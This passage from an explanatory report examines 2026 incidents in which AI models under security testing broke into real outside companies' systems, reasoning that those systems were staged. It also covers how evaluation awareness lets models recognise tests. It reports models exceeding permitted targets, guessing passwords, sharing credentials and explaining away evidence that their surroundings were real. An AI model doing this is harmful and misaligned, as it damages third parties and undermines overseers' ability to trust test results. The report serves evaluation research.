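All the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". But by September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it attributed them partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that its surroundings were real. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

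Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or finding them in a public repository.

### Conditions the earlier tests had not included

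Anthropic's pre-release audits of these models' behaviour had not revealed a problem this severe. The company says it had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted targets. Passing any number of exercises without this combination would give no evidence of how a model behaves when it is present.

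The length of the runs, about 10 to 34 hours, also mattered. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about its first 1,800 actions attacking the permitted target, then found the real company at about action 1,816. A test with a limit of 1,800 actions would have recorded no attack on an outsider. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of steps to its audits.

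OpenAI's tests did include 198 tasks, out of 898 in ExploitGym, that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that did most of the damage ran at very high reasoning settings. The incident therefore combined a hard task, a persistent model and a way to communicate.

The runs were also not independent trials, because the agents shared credentials and methods through the message board. One agent's discovery therefore changed what the others did.

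### How often it happens

An incident report shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. The rate depends on which runs an evaluator includes in the denominator, as Anthropic's figures show.

| Sample | Runs with harmful actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Evaluation runs in its July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
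| Simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% of 150 | 1 in 3 |
| Simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 4 in 5 |

None of these is the rate users should expect. The widest search includes huge numbers of runs in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone. In the simulated replication, another AI system set up an impossible task and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran their tests without the safeguards that protect their released models. OpenAI found that the software and instructions surrounding a model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

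The count of seven also depends on the search. Anthropic's first scan looked for internet addresses and similar signs, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The scan found all four known incidents again. If they were typical, finding all four would give 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. The catch rate could be lower for a type of incident that nobody has noticed yet.

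Counting incidents across companies is even less reliable. Anthropic's four, Meta's one and Google's three all happened in tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular, whose spokesperson told Sabin that Google's case had the same security issues as the others. The eight incidents are not independent pieces of evidence, just as prompts from a single template are not. Companies also don't always disclose what they find. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google chose not to publish its incidents because the model stopped each time, and confirmed them only after a newspaper report.

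Public lists can count the same event more than once. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents covers Meta's case in two entries, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026). A third, *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), combines it with an unrelated court case.

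Good behaviour in a few incidents is equally hard to generalise. Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, but even if these were independent, they give 95% confidence only that it would stop at least 37% of the time in similar situations. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, which looked reassuring in July. But when Anthropic restarted the model many times from the point where it had backed away, it backed away again in only about 5.5% of the reruns.

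### Models that can tell a test from real use

Tests predict how a model will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way in both. That may not hold if the model detects that it is in an evaluation, which METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, calls evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test and still fail in real use.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of test instances as tests and never fails on those, but fails on the rest at its real-use rate r. The test then measures a failure rate of (1 − a) × r. If a is 29%, the real rate is 1.4 times the measured one, a small correction. But this assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test. If it mainly recognises the staged emergencies, where its worst behaviour would appear, the test could miss nearly all of that behaviour.

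*Evaluation Awareness* summarises the system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Using the model's internal activations, researchers estimated that it was aware of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. By individual turn, they found no awareness in 83.0% of cases and unclear signs in 9.4%. In 6.5%, the activations suggested awareness that the model did not express, and in 1.1% it expressed the suspicion in words. Someone who read only the text would therefore have missed about six in seven of the clear cases. Anthropic considered the rate low enough to leave it with "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior".

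Anthropic reports a stronger effect in the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5. The model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activations. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time*, a second-hand account, gives figures of 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

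All these numbers depend on a tool that interprets activations, and nobody has an independent record of what a model took its situation to be. The numbers also come from different models and tests, so the difference between 26% and 29% isn't meaningful. A high rate can make a test unusable. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results for one set of extreme scenarios because the model so often remarked that they were tests.

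The 2026 incidents show the opposite mistake, a model taking real use for a test. Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 on the systems it reached as proof that they were staged. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations. The mistake also makes the replication rates harder to interpret. In every replication run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so Anthropic can't tell how many of those runs would have ended the same way on the real internet.

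Records of real use avoid part of this problem, since a model that behaves well only in tests would eventually misbehave in front of users. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR said it was more confident in its conclusions because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of that model had entered outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents.
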